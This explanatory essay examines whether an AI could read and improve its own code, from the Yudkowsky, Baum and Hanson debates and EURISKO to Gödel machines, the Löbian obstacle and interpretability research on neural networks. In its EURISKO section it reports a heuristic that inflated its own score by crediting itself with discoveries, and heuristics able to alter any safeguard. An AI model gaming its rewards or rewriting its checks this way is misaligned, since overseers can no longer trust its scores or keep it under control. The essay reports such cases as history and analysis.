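The computer scientist Eric Baum argued in *What Is Thought?* (2004) that the mind is a compact program that evolution found through an enormous search. The program is compact because it exploits regularities in the world. But a short program can still be very hard to understand, especially if no person wrote it.

In July 2006, Baum and Yudkowsky discussed the 2002 paper on a mailing list. Baum suggested that the top level of an intelligent system might be very simple. For example, many small programs could bid for the right to act, and an auctioneer program could pick the highest bid. The auctioneer would need no information about how the bidders work. Baum thought that improving only the bidders could make the whole system as intelligent as one liked. If so, an AI that read its own top-level code would learn very little about why it was intelligent.

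Yudkowsky replied that it did not matter where the improvements happened, because the AI could apply its whole intelligence to any part of itself, including the bidders. This is a good answer if the AI can understand the bidders, but they are the part that Baum expected a long search to produce.

Baum also wrote that producing the software for intelligence was NP-hard, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Yudkowsky objected that with such a problem, failed attempts give no information about where to find a rare solution. For comparison, a combination lock with ten digits has ten billion combinations. A thief may have to try nearly all of them if the lock clicks only when all ten digits are right, but needs at most 100 tries if it clicks whenever one digit is right. If evolution had faced the first kind of lock, it would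 have produced no intelligence at all until it hit on human beings by luck, and Yudkowsky thought that some 10^44 attempts would have been far too few for that. Evolution did find a series of better and better brains, so partial solutions must have helped it find better ones.

Yudkowsky was too strict about NP-hard problems. Finding the shortest route through many cities is NP-hard, yet swapping a few stops can usually shorten a bad route. He agreed that finding the best possible intelligence would be NP-hard, and he seems right that finding a better one need not be. But this does little to support the case for a readable AI. If evolution could build intelligence by keeping small improvements, without understanding anything, a training program might do so too, and neither would produce an explanation of how the resulting intelligence works.

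They also disagreed about why people are so much smarter than apes. Baum credited language, which let millions of people pass on and improve ways of thinking, such as proving theorems from axioms. Yudkowsky thought that these ways of thinking work only because a brain carries them out. A person who hears "try to falsify your theories" may become a better scientist, but carving the words on a rock does nothing. Early AI researchers wrote down what they knew about being a scientist, but their programs did not become scientists, because the researchers could not see the machinery their own rules relied on.

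Baum said he saw no real difference between weak and strong self-improvement. Yudkowsky told him to try thinking his neurons into running at 200 million cycles a second instead of 200. Yudkowsky called this a "cheap shot" but thought it was valid, and he expected that equally large improvements were possible in the brain's software. But speed is an unusually easy case, because someone can want faster neurons without knowing what any of them compute. To rewrite the software, they would have to know what it does.

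### Hanson: many small pieces

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in the 2008 debate. He distinguished an AI's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small pieces that developers can add or replace separately. If researchers found twenty deep insights into architecture and each doubled a system's effectiveness, together they would make it 2^20, or about a million, times as effective. Hanson thought even this would be nowhere near enough for the explosion Yudkowsky expected. He also saw no sign of such a series of insights. AI researchers seemed to him to be mostly rearranging a few old ideas in systems that knew too little.

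If most of an AI's ability lies in its content, being able to read itself helps it less. If each improvement to the content made the system 0.01% more effective, matching the twenty insights would take about 139,000 improvements. An AI that understood every piece of itself would still have to find them all. It might do so faster than people could, but no single discovery would put it far ahead.

Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help them build better tools. In 1968 they showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving the tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the tools had helped too little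 with the work of improving them. In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got many details right, not because anyone has a theory of cities.

Hanson also defended Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and colleagues entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat believed that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc knew almost nothing, and proposed testing a program by replacing all its English names with random strings and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with a little simple mathematics. Hanson answered that replacing every word a person spoke or heard would ruin their conversation as well. Whoever was right about Cyc, the test suggests that people may find a program easy to read because it is full of familiar words, yet learn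 little from those words about what it can do.

Yudkowsky believed that architecture mattered much more than Hanson allowed. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA, but nobody can explain to one that Paris is the capital of France, and four chimpanzees together cannot do what one person can. This is decent evidence that intelligence takes more than a large collection of facts. It is weaker evidence that intelligence depends on deep insights into design, since a chimpanzee's brain is also only a quarter the size of a human's.

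Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, but developers instead trained language models on enormous amounts of ordinary writing. His other claim, that an AI would need to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", was a better guess. Language models get most of their knowledge from human writing and store it in their weights.

Yudkowsky himself gave a reason to expect such content to be hard to read. He imagined two AIs with identical source code that see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are soon in different languages. They could not simply exchange what they had learned, and it would usually be easier to share the raw data and learn from it separately. Yudkowsky meant this as an argument against Hanson's picture of many AIs trading skills. But it also means that an AI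 could know its source code perfectly and still not be able to read what another copy of the same program had learned.

He nevertheless expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to come to understand itself. During the debate he listed some outcomes that should not happen if he was right. In one, an AI rarely modifies itself, but programmers improve it until it is somewhat smarter than any human, and it keeps getting smarter at a steady pace without ever gaining insight into how it works. Hanson's account gives no reason to find that surprising.

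## Does access to its own code let a program improve itself?

Some programs could read and change their own code long before anyone trained a language model. The best known is EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat began planning in 1976 and had running at Stanford by the early 1980s. EURISKO kept its rules in a form designed for editing and spent part of its time rewriting them. It won two national tournaments of a war game, but its attempts to rewrite the code that controlled it only produced bugs.

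### How EURISKO rewrote its rules

EURISKO grew out of AM, an earlier program of Lenat's that looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. AM started with simple set concepts and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for making new concepts and judging which were worth pursuing. It arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, and then slowed down. Haase (1986) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM's concepts had outgrown its heuristics. Lenat therefore wanted a program that could discover heuristics the way AM had discovered mathematical concepts.

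In the program Lenat described in his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, every concept was a "unit", like a form with labeled slots. The unit for a weapon, for instance, had slots for what kind of thing it was, how useful it had been, and who had created it. Each heuristic was also a unit, with slots for when it applied and what it did. A heuristic that altered concepts could therefore alter other heuristics.

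In an example Lenat gave, a heuristic called H12 had a slot containing a quick test of whether it might be relevant to a task, which saved running a slower, stricter test every time. Another heuristic suggested generalizing anything that had often been useful, as H12 had. EURISKO therefore made a copy of H12 and changed the copy's quick test from the form "A and B" to "A or B". The copy passed the quick test much more often than H12 did, but it passed the strict test no more often, so the change gained nothing.

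EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, another was never to generalize the quick test, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot. Most such heuristics are too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. The first and a variant of the second became permanent.

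This is a small case of what Yudkowsky called strong self-improvement, because EURISKO became less likely to make one kind of bad edit to its own rules. But it learned to avoid the edit by making it and counting the results. A programmer could have predicted those results, since loosening a quick test cannot help a rule pass the strict test that follows.

### Winning at Traveller

EURISKO's most famous success was in the game Traveller, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat typed in 146 units that described the game. EURISKO then simulated battles, compared the winning and losing fleets, and turned the differences into rules for designing ships.

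Most entrants in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost 5, which left 81 against 15. EURISKO won the tournament. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmored ships.

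EURISKO was good at finding loopholes. When a shot hit a ship's crew, the rules cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

EURISKO had a lot of help from Lenat. The work took 1,300 hours of computing time, and about every 12 hours he went through the results, deleted rules he thought were wrong, and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and said neither could have won alone. The tournaments are therefore weak evidence of how far EURISKO could have gone by itself. Most of what it learned was also about how to play Traveller rather than how to learn.

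In mathematics, which people had already explored thoroughly, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours. About 200 were interesting, and 11 of those were valuable new heuristics, but none of the 11 was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

### Editing its own program

Lenat also gave EURISKO units that described about half of its own functions and 200 common functions of Interlisp, the version of the programming language Lisp in which it ran. Among the Interlisp functions were EQ, which checks whether two names refer to the same object in memory, and EQUAL, which also accepts separate objects with the same contents. Two identical shopping lists on different pieces of paper are EQUAL but not EQ.

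In Lisp, EQ tests whether two values are the same object, while the slower EQUAL also accepts copies. EURISKO inferred from examples that EQ was a special case of EQUAL, then went through its own code replacing each with the other. Replacing EQ with EQUAL was mostly useless, and the reverse mostly caused bugs, as one would expect wherever the program had to recognize a copy. A few of the changes did improve EURISKO. Its experiments also revealed a fault in Interlisp that made EQUAL needlessly slow, which programmers then fixed.

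EURISKO's main loop chose what to work on and which heuristics to use. Lenat had stored this loop as units too, so that the program could change its own control code, but he reported that such changes had "always resulted in bugs". He blamed EURISKO's inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning.

Full access to the code also caused problems. A new heuristic called H59 quickly reached nearly the highest possible score, and at first Lenat could not see why. Whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could change any safeguard Lenat added, so he finally had to protect a small part of the code from modification. EURISKO also produced a heuristic for removing all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. Luckily, this heuristic was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

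### Why small edits worked and then stopped working

Lenat found that his program EURISKO's changes to a large, undivided piece of code almost never made sense. It edited programs successfully only when he had broken them up into units, in which each slot held a small piece of code with a known purpose, so a change to it usually made sense.

He used the same idea to explain AM. AM defined each mathematical concept by a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. In English, the program for a set of sets amounts to this:

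```
s is a set, and every member of s is a set
```

Lisp has its roots in mathematics, so many useful mathematical ideas have short definitions in it, and a small change to one definition often gives another useful idea. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, a 1984 paper by Lenat and Brown, therefore stressed the relationship between a concept's form and its content.

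Short definitions matter because the number of possible programs grows quickly with their length. In a language with 20 symbols, there are 3.2 million strings of 5 symbols but about 10^26 of 20. A program that makes changes without understanding them has some chance of finding a good short string, but almost none of finding a good long one.

When Lenat first tried to apply AM's methods to heuristics, each heuristic had just two main slots, "if" and "then", and the code in one of them could run to more than a page. The results were terrible. Over six years he and EURISKO divided these slots into many specialized ones, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. AM's editing methods then began to produce good heuristics again.

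Useful changes become rarer again as a program builds on its own discoveries. AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and fewer and fewer of its changes produced anything useful. EURISKO could postpone this decline by inventing new slots, adding an average of one for every seven heuristics it found.

Haase, who was rewriting EURISKO at MIT, agreed with this diagnosis but thought it incomplete, because a discovery program also has to be able to work on whatever it discovers. One of AM's heuristics replaced every item in a list with the letter T, so every list of three items became T T T. Lenat recognized the results as numbers, and most of AM's best discoveries followed from them. But the heuristic worked with only a few simple ways of altering lists, so it could not find similar patterns among the numbers it had produced.

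Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained in *Lenat's AM program* (1987) that Lenat and his coauthors had blamed AM's limits on a lack of new heuristics, then on how it represented concepts, and then on a lack of common-sense knowledge. He was not convinced by any of these explanations, and said nobody had properly tested them. He suspected that AM's methods of combining concepts would have produced interesting mathematics in any language. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had used similar methods to rediscover addition, square roots and logarithms by brute force, without touching the code that defined the starting concepts.

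If Dietterich was right, AM is poor evidence about the value of editing code. The diagnosis has better support in EURISKO's case, because the results improved as the pieces of code got smaller. But Lenat changed many other things in those six years, so the smaller pieces may not have caused the improvement.

In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*, a programmer who posts as White_Flame reported finding the two programs in November 2023 among Lenat's old Stanford files, which were password-protected until his death. Another user soon got EURISKO running with almost no changes. White_Flame described the code as dense and often uncommented, so even EURISKO was only partly readable.

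In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that EURISKO stalled because it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the bad options. This seems right, so EURISKO's failure does not refute the argument for seed AI. EURISKO could edit its rules but did not understand programming, whereas Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to be very good at programming. The failure does show that access to readable code is not enough, since how much a program gains from its code also depends on how well it can read that code.

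### A compiler applied to itself

Even a program that edits code without making mistakes can run out of improvements almost at once. Yampolskiy imagined taking a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster and applying it to its own source code. The first round might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more rounds there would be nothing left to gain. These numbers are only an illustration, but the pattern is realistic. If each percentage is a cut in running time, a job that took 100 seconds would take 80 after the first round and 77.6 after the second.

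The gains stop because the faster program applies the same list of optimizations as the slower one, only sooner. A second round may improve the code a little more because the first can create new openings. For example, removing a repeated calculation may leave a stored value with no use. After that, the program has applied every optimization it has. Compiler developers rely on this in testing. They have the compiler translate its own source code, have the resulting program translate the same source code again, and check that the two outputs are identical.

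Such a program stays in the first of Yudkowsky's four epochs unless it can invent a new trick. Yampolskiy reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that can repeatedly replace their algorithms with fundamentally different ones, so he did not count this program's gains.

### A program that proves its improvements

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would change its own code only after proving that the change was worthwhile. He called it a Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 had constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

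A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for whatever task it has, such as controlling a robot. Alongside this runs a second program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware step by step, the machine's complete initial code (including the proof searcher), what is known about its surroundings, and how it earns rewards. Let u stand for the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. It may replace any part of itself, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that

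u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the current code for now).

The right-hand side covers everything the machine might do if it waited, such as finding an even better change later. A proof thus shows that making the change now is better than waiting, not just that the new code is better than the old. Schmidhuber therefore called the changes globally optimal, provided that the axioms are true.

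Suppose the machine earns rewards by sorting lists, which it does by comparing every item with every other. For 1,000 items this takes 499,500 comparisons. A method that sorts small groups and then merges them needs at most about 10,000. The machine can prove that both methods always give the same result and that the second takes fewer steps. If its axioms also imply that many more lists will arrive, it can prove that switching will earn it more reward.

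Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves itself on a useful scale. One reason is that finding proofs takes so much computation. Schmidhuber suggested a method that tries all possible proof-searching programs at once and gives shorter ones more time, with a program of L bits getting 1/2^L of the total. A program of 100 bits would get its first turn after about 10^30 steps, which is some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Yampolskiy called this type of search optimal in theory but not feasible in practice. But the designers could start the machine with a much better theorem prover, so this problem may not be permanent.

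A faster prover would still need axioms that describe the machine's surroundings accurately enough to show that a change will improve its results over its whole remaining life. Such axioms can be written for sorting lists, but not for tasks without an exact definition, such as recognizing a smiling face. The machine would also have to pass up any real improvement that had no proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, presented by another group in 2025, also rewrites its own code, but it tests changes instead of proving that they help.

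### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as if it meant that no program could understand programs. Suppose somebody has a checker that takes any program and correctly says whether it doubles every number it receives. To find out whether some other program P ever stops, one could write this:

```
run P, and ignore its output
then return 2*n
```

The new program doubles numbers if P stops, but if P runs forever, it never reaches its second line. The checker would therefore reveal whether P stops, for every P, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. The same argument proves the theorem for nearly any other property of what a program computes.

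The trick works only if nobody understands P, but people have proved a great deal about programs designed to be verified. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves exactly as specified. The program had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines.

Yampolskiy applied the theorem correctly. He wrote that it is a problem for an AI that searches through all possible programs and must test whether each is intelligent, but not for programs designed for a specific purpose. Such programs can still be hard to compare. If one version of an AI is better at chess and another at poker, it may not be clear which is the improvement. An AI would also have to judge the intelligence of successors smarter than itself.

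An AI can get around Rice's theorem by rejecting any change whose effects it cannot work out, as a Gödel machine does. It will miss some good changes, but it can keep improving without finding every possible improvement.

### Why a proof-based AI has trouble trusting its successor

An AI that wants a proof before every change runs into a different problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. They called it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose an AI acts only when a formal system T, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check each of the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs to prove in T, for every action a:

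if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.

By Löb's theorem, if a formal system T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T also proves X. Suppose an AI uses T to prove "if T proves X, then X" for every X, including "pressing the red button is safe". T then proves that pressing the red button is safe, whatever the button does. The same is true of every other action, so a proof of safety in T would not distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

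The simplest case shows why something like this must be true. If X is "0 = 1", then "if T proves X, then X" means that T never proves 0 = 1, which is the same as T being consistent. Gödel had already shown in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

The AI can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system, because a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor then needs an even weaker system for its own successor. If the chain has ten systems, the AI can rewrite itself nine times before it runs out of weaker systems and can no longer approve a successor this way.

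Yudkowsky and Herreshoff suggested several ways around the obstacle but did not regard any as a full solution. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed that some attempts to avoid it lead to another problem, the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, an AI has to press a button at some point but does not care when. If it fully trusts its successor to make sure someone presses the button, it can leave the job to the successor. If every successor reasons the same way, no one ever presses it.

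In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues took an approach based on probability instead of proof. They published an algorithm called a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It learns to treat its later probabilities as more reliable than its current ones, roughly as a person expects to have better opinions after thinking for longer. This avoids the obstacle for beliefs, but the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and it does not choose actions or design successors.

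The obstacle matters most for Yudkowsky's hope that an AI could prove that its goals would survive a long series of rewrites. It does not stop an AI from improving itself. People install software updates without proof that they are safe, and an AI could do the same if it accepted the risk. An AI can still prove particular facts about its successor, such as that a new sorting routine works, but it cannot prove in advance that everything the successor will ever prove is true.

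### Whether a mind can understand itself

Yampolskiy also collected arguments that self-understanding is impossible in principle. One is that a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and perhaps every mind is too complicated to understand itself. Another is that a system that used all of its memory to model itself would have no room to record the results, and it would also have to model any memory it added.

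The memory argument shows that a computer cannot run a complete simulation of itself inside itself at full speed, but understanding a program does not require simulating everything it does. Kleene's theorem shows that a program can have its own full description without an endless series of copies within copies. It can also read that description a piece at a time. A compiler that translates its own source code does this, without holding the whole program in memory at once. Programmers likewise maintain operating systems with tens of millions of lines of code, although no single person understands all of the code.

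Yampolskiy gave a short proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible, but it works only if everything a program could ever become counts as something it can already do. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, changes its own code, and then solves it. The change was part of how the program solved the problem, so according to the proof the program could solve it all along, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same reasoning would prove that nobody can learn French, because anyone who learned it must already have been able to speak it.

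Yampolskiy repeats an argument from Matt Mahoney that a program gains hardly any information by rewriting itself if it gets none from outside. The version it reaches after a million rewrites can be described as "start with the first version and let it rewrite itself a million times". The number one million takes up only 20 bits, so in this sense the later version contains hardly any more information than the first. But it may still be much more capable. A short program that searches every possible line of play could play perfect checkers, given enough time, and a version that had saved the results would play just as well instantly. The argument does not apply to an AI that reads or does experiments, because it gets information from outside.

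Yampolskiy's most serious worry is that as a system grows, it may become harder to understand faster than it becomes better at understanding. Whether this happens depends largely on how the system is organized. If a program has 1,000 parts and any of them can affect any other, there are 499,500 pairs of parts that can interact, and doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If each part is connected to only five others, there are 2,500 pairs, and doubling the parts only doubles the pairs. Studying one part at a time works well in the program with few connections, but in the fully connected one, somebody could understand every part separately and still be unable to predict what a change to one of them would do.

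## How much of a trained neural network can people read?

Nobody planned how a language model is organized internally, because its abilities lie in weights that no one chose. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithms a trained network has learned. They have explained a few tiny networks almost completely, but in large models they have traced only some of the steps behind some answers.

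### Grown rather than built

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared language models with ordinary software. A character in a video game speaks a line because a programmer put it there, but when a language model summarizes a financial document, nobody can say exactly why it chose one word over another. Amodei repeated a remark by his co-founder Chris Olah that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Like a gardener who chooses the plant, the water and the trellis, developers choose the network's general layout, its data and its training method, but they don't decide the exact structure that results.

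Yudkowsky now describes AI in much the same way. The chapter "Grown, Not Crafted" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Soares, argues that engineers understand the process that produces an AI but not the AI itself.

This drops the 2002 argument's assumption that an AI's builders would know what each part of it was for. A language model as capable as its developers could still take over their work on the training code. But it would have no existing understanding of its own weights to build on, because the developers never understood them. A much smarter AI might one day be able to read weights that people cannot, but it would have to do the research first.

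### Why weights are hard to read

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025 for anyone to download, has about a trillion weights. Reading them at one per second would take a person almost 32,000 years.

Size is probably not the main difficulty, since people also maintain very large programs. The labels in a model's weights file give only the layer and type of each block of numbers, not its purpose, and the file has no comments or variable names like `unpaid_invoices`.

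Researchers have tried to add the names afterwards by watching when each unit, or neuron, becomes active. This had some success with networks that recognize images. For instance, researchers found a neuron that responded to cars and worked out that it relied on other neurons that responded to wheels in the lower part of the picture. Anthropic's researchers tried the same with language models in 2021. A few neurons were readable, but Amodei called the vast majority "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts".

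The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that stands for a concept, such as a city or a tone of voice. If every feature had a neuron to itself, 1,000 neurons could represent only 1,000 features. A network can fit in more by giving each feature a combination of neurons. Here is a made-up example with three features and two neurons:

| Feature | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 |
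|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | 1 | 0 |
| Texas | -0.5 | 0.87 |
| Trigonometry | -0.5 | -0.87 |

To measure how strongly a feature is present, a later layer can multiply each neuron's activation by the number in that feature's row and add the results. When the text is about rabbits, this gives 1 for rabbits and -0.5 for each of the others, and a relu turns the negative numbers into 0. If rabbits and Texas come up together, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the result for each feature is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three come up together, the activations cancel out and the layer can't detect any of them. The arrangement works best when features rarely occur together, which is often the case because most concepts are absent from most texts.

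Someone inspecting the neurons one at a time would find that neuron 1 responds to all three subjects, though they are unrelated, and that no single neuron represents Texas. Real language models have thousands of activations at each layer, enough for an enormous number of combinations that barely interfere with each other. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons with several unrelated jobs can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features, so finding such neurons does not prove superposition.

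Even a complete list of features would not explain how the model uses them. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. Slightly simplified, the total after L layers is

h_L = h_0 + (A_1 + M_1) + (A_2 + M_2) + … + (A_L + M_L),

where h_0 represents the input, A_k is what layer k adds by moving information between words (a step called attention), and M_k is what it adds by processing each word separately. Each layer works from the total so far, so its contribution can depend on anything that any earlier layer added. A model with 60 layers has 1,770 pairs of layers that might interact, and each layer contains thousands of neurons. In this respect a transformer resembles Yampolskiy's worst case, a program in which any part can affect any other.

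Experiments don't always show what a part does, either. When researchers disable one component, later ones sometimes compensate. Many recent models also divide the M step among as many as 256 smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. Changing one activation can then alter which experts the later layers use, which makes the effects of the change harder to trace.

### Reading a network that adds

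Researchers have overcome these difficulties in some small networks. The best-known example does clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. In Python the whole task is one line:

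```
return (a + b) % 113
```

The sign `%` gives the remainder after division.

The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied has a single layer and about 227,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorized these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it quite suddenly got nearly all of the rest right. They studied its weights and activations and found that it turns numbers into angles and adds them by rotation.

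For some whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, and does the same with b. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Adding 113 to a number rotates it by a whole number of full turns, which changes neither its sine nor its cosine, so the network never has to subtract 113. Finally, it gives every possible answer c the score

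cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The network does this with five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. With only one value, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. For example, 100 + 50 is 37 on this clock, but with k = 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. If all five values count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

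Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by altering the network. When they replaced the activations of 433 of its 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines, its accuracy did not change. Its error rose sharply when they removed the part of the output that came from any one of the five values of k, and fell when they removed everything except those five parts. By studying the weights, they could also see the rotation method develop steadily over thousands of training rounds in which the network's results on new sums hardly improved.

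This is about as complete a reading of a trained transformer as anyone has achieved, but the network is still much harder to edit than the line of Python. Someone who wanted a clock with 127 hours would change one number in the code. In the network, the number 113 affects the angles for all the inputs and the scores for all the outputs, so an editor would have to recalculate tens of thousands of weights or retrain the network.

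An AI that understood itself this well could replace the part of its network that adds with a line of code, which would be faster and never wrong. But addition is an unusually favorable case because people already knew a short program for it, whereas nobody knows a short program for writing a good summary, and there may not be one. Nanda and colleagues also needed a lot of manual work to understand one small network, and thought that larger models would require automated methods.

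What people can read in a network also depends on what they look for. Networks that multiply on the 113-hour clock seemed to use a much messier method than networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to researchers' use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. On this clock, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. For example, 7 is 3^8 and 49 is 3^16, so their product is 3^24, which is 4. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the network's weights show a simple pattern, and the network turns multiplication into addition.

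Careful explanations can also turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe how, in 2023, one group explained networks trained on a more general kind of arithmetic. In 2024, another group argued that this explanation left things out and offered a different one. In 2025, a third group found both explanations incomplete and proposed one that covered the two.

### Tracing the steps in a large model

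In a large model, researchers usually start by trying to untangle the features. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the model's activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list. If h stands for the activations, D for the list of features and z for the strength of each feature, then training makes

‖h − Dz‖² + λ·(|z_1| + |z_2| + …)

as small as possible. The first term measures how badly the description fits. The second keeps most of the strengths at zero, and the number λ sets how much this matters compared with a good fit. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest, or have a language model do so.

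Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet this way. Strengthening the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. If Amodei's guess of a billion concepts is right, 30 million is only about 3% of the total.

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how features affect each other. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. They used a replacement model that imitates the original but has 30 million features in place of its neurons. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), explains the replacement model in detail.

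For each prompt, the researchers copy the original model's attention patterns into the replacement and correct the replacement's activations wherever they differ from the original's. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, drop the weak connections, and group similar features by hand. This produces an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the replacement, they test it by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model.

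For instance, Haiku correctly gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model worked out the state as an intermediate step, although it also used a shortcut that led more directly from Dallas to Austin.

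Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in these cases they discovered only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, and they thought a faithful description would require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". People also needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

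An attribution graph also covers much less than source code does, because it explains how the model handled one prompt, whereas a line of code determines what the program does with every input. Other graphs suggest that Haiku adds two numbers by working out the last digit and the rough size of the answer separately, even though, when asked, it describes the method children learn at school. To get this evidence, researchers had to run Haiku on particular sums. As *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out, most interpretability methods need activations from a running network, so using them is more like watching a program run than reading it.

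Amodei wrote in April 2025 that such results made him feel the field was on the verge of a major breakthrough. He was willing to bet that within 5 to 10 years the field would have a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, and said that Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models by 2027. He compared such diagnosis to an MRI scan, which suggests a lower standard than the argument for seed AI requires. A doctor can find a tumor on a scan without knowing how the brain thinks or how to make it think better.

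### Networks trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with most weights set to zero to make them easier to read. After every training step, their program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest networks, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, so it cannot easily serve many functions, and a person can check where every connection goes.

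These networks learned to predict Python code. Text in Python can be in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. Gao and colleagues found one network's entire mechanism for matching them, which had 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the network predicts.

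Another mechanism determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the network to close a list within a list with too few brackets. When they tested it, the network made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. An AI would need the sort of understanding that made this prediction possible to improve its own design on purpose.

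On average, the mechanisms in sparse networks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can understand many of the nonzero weights in sparse networks individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

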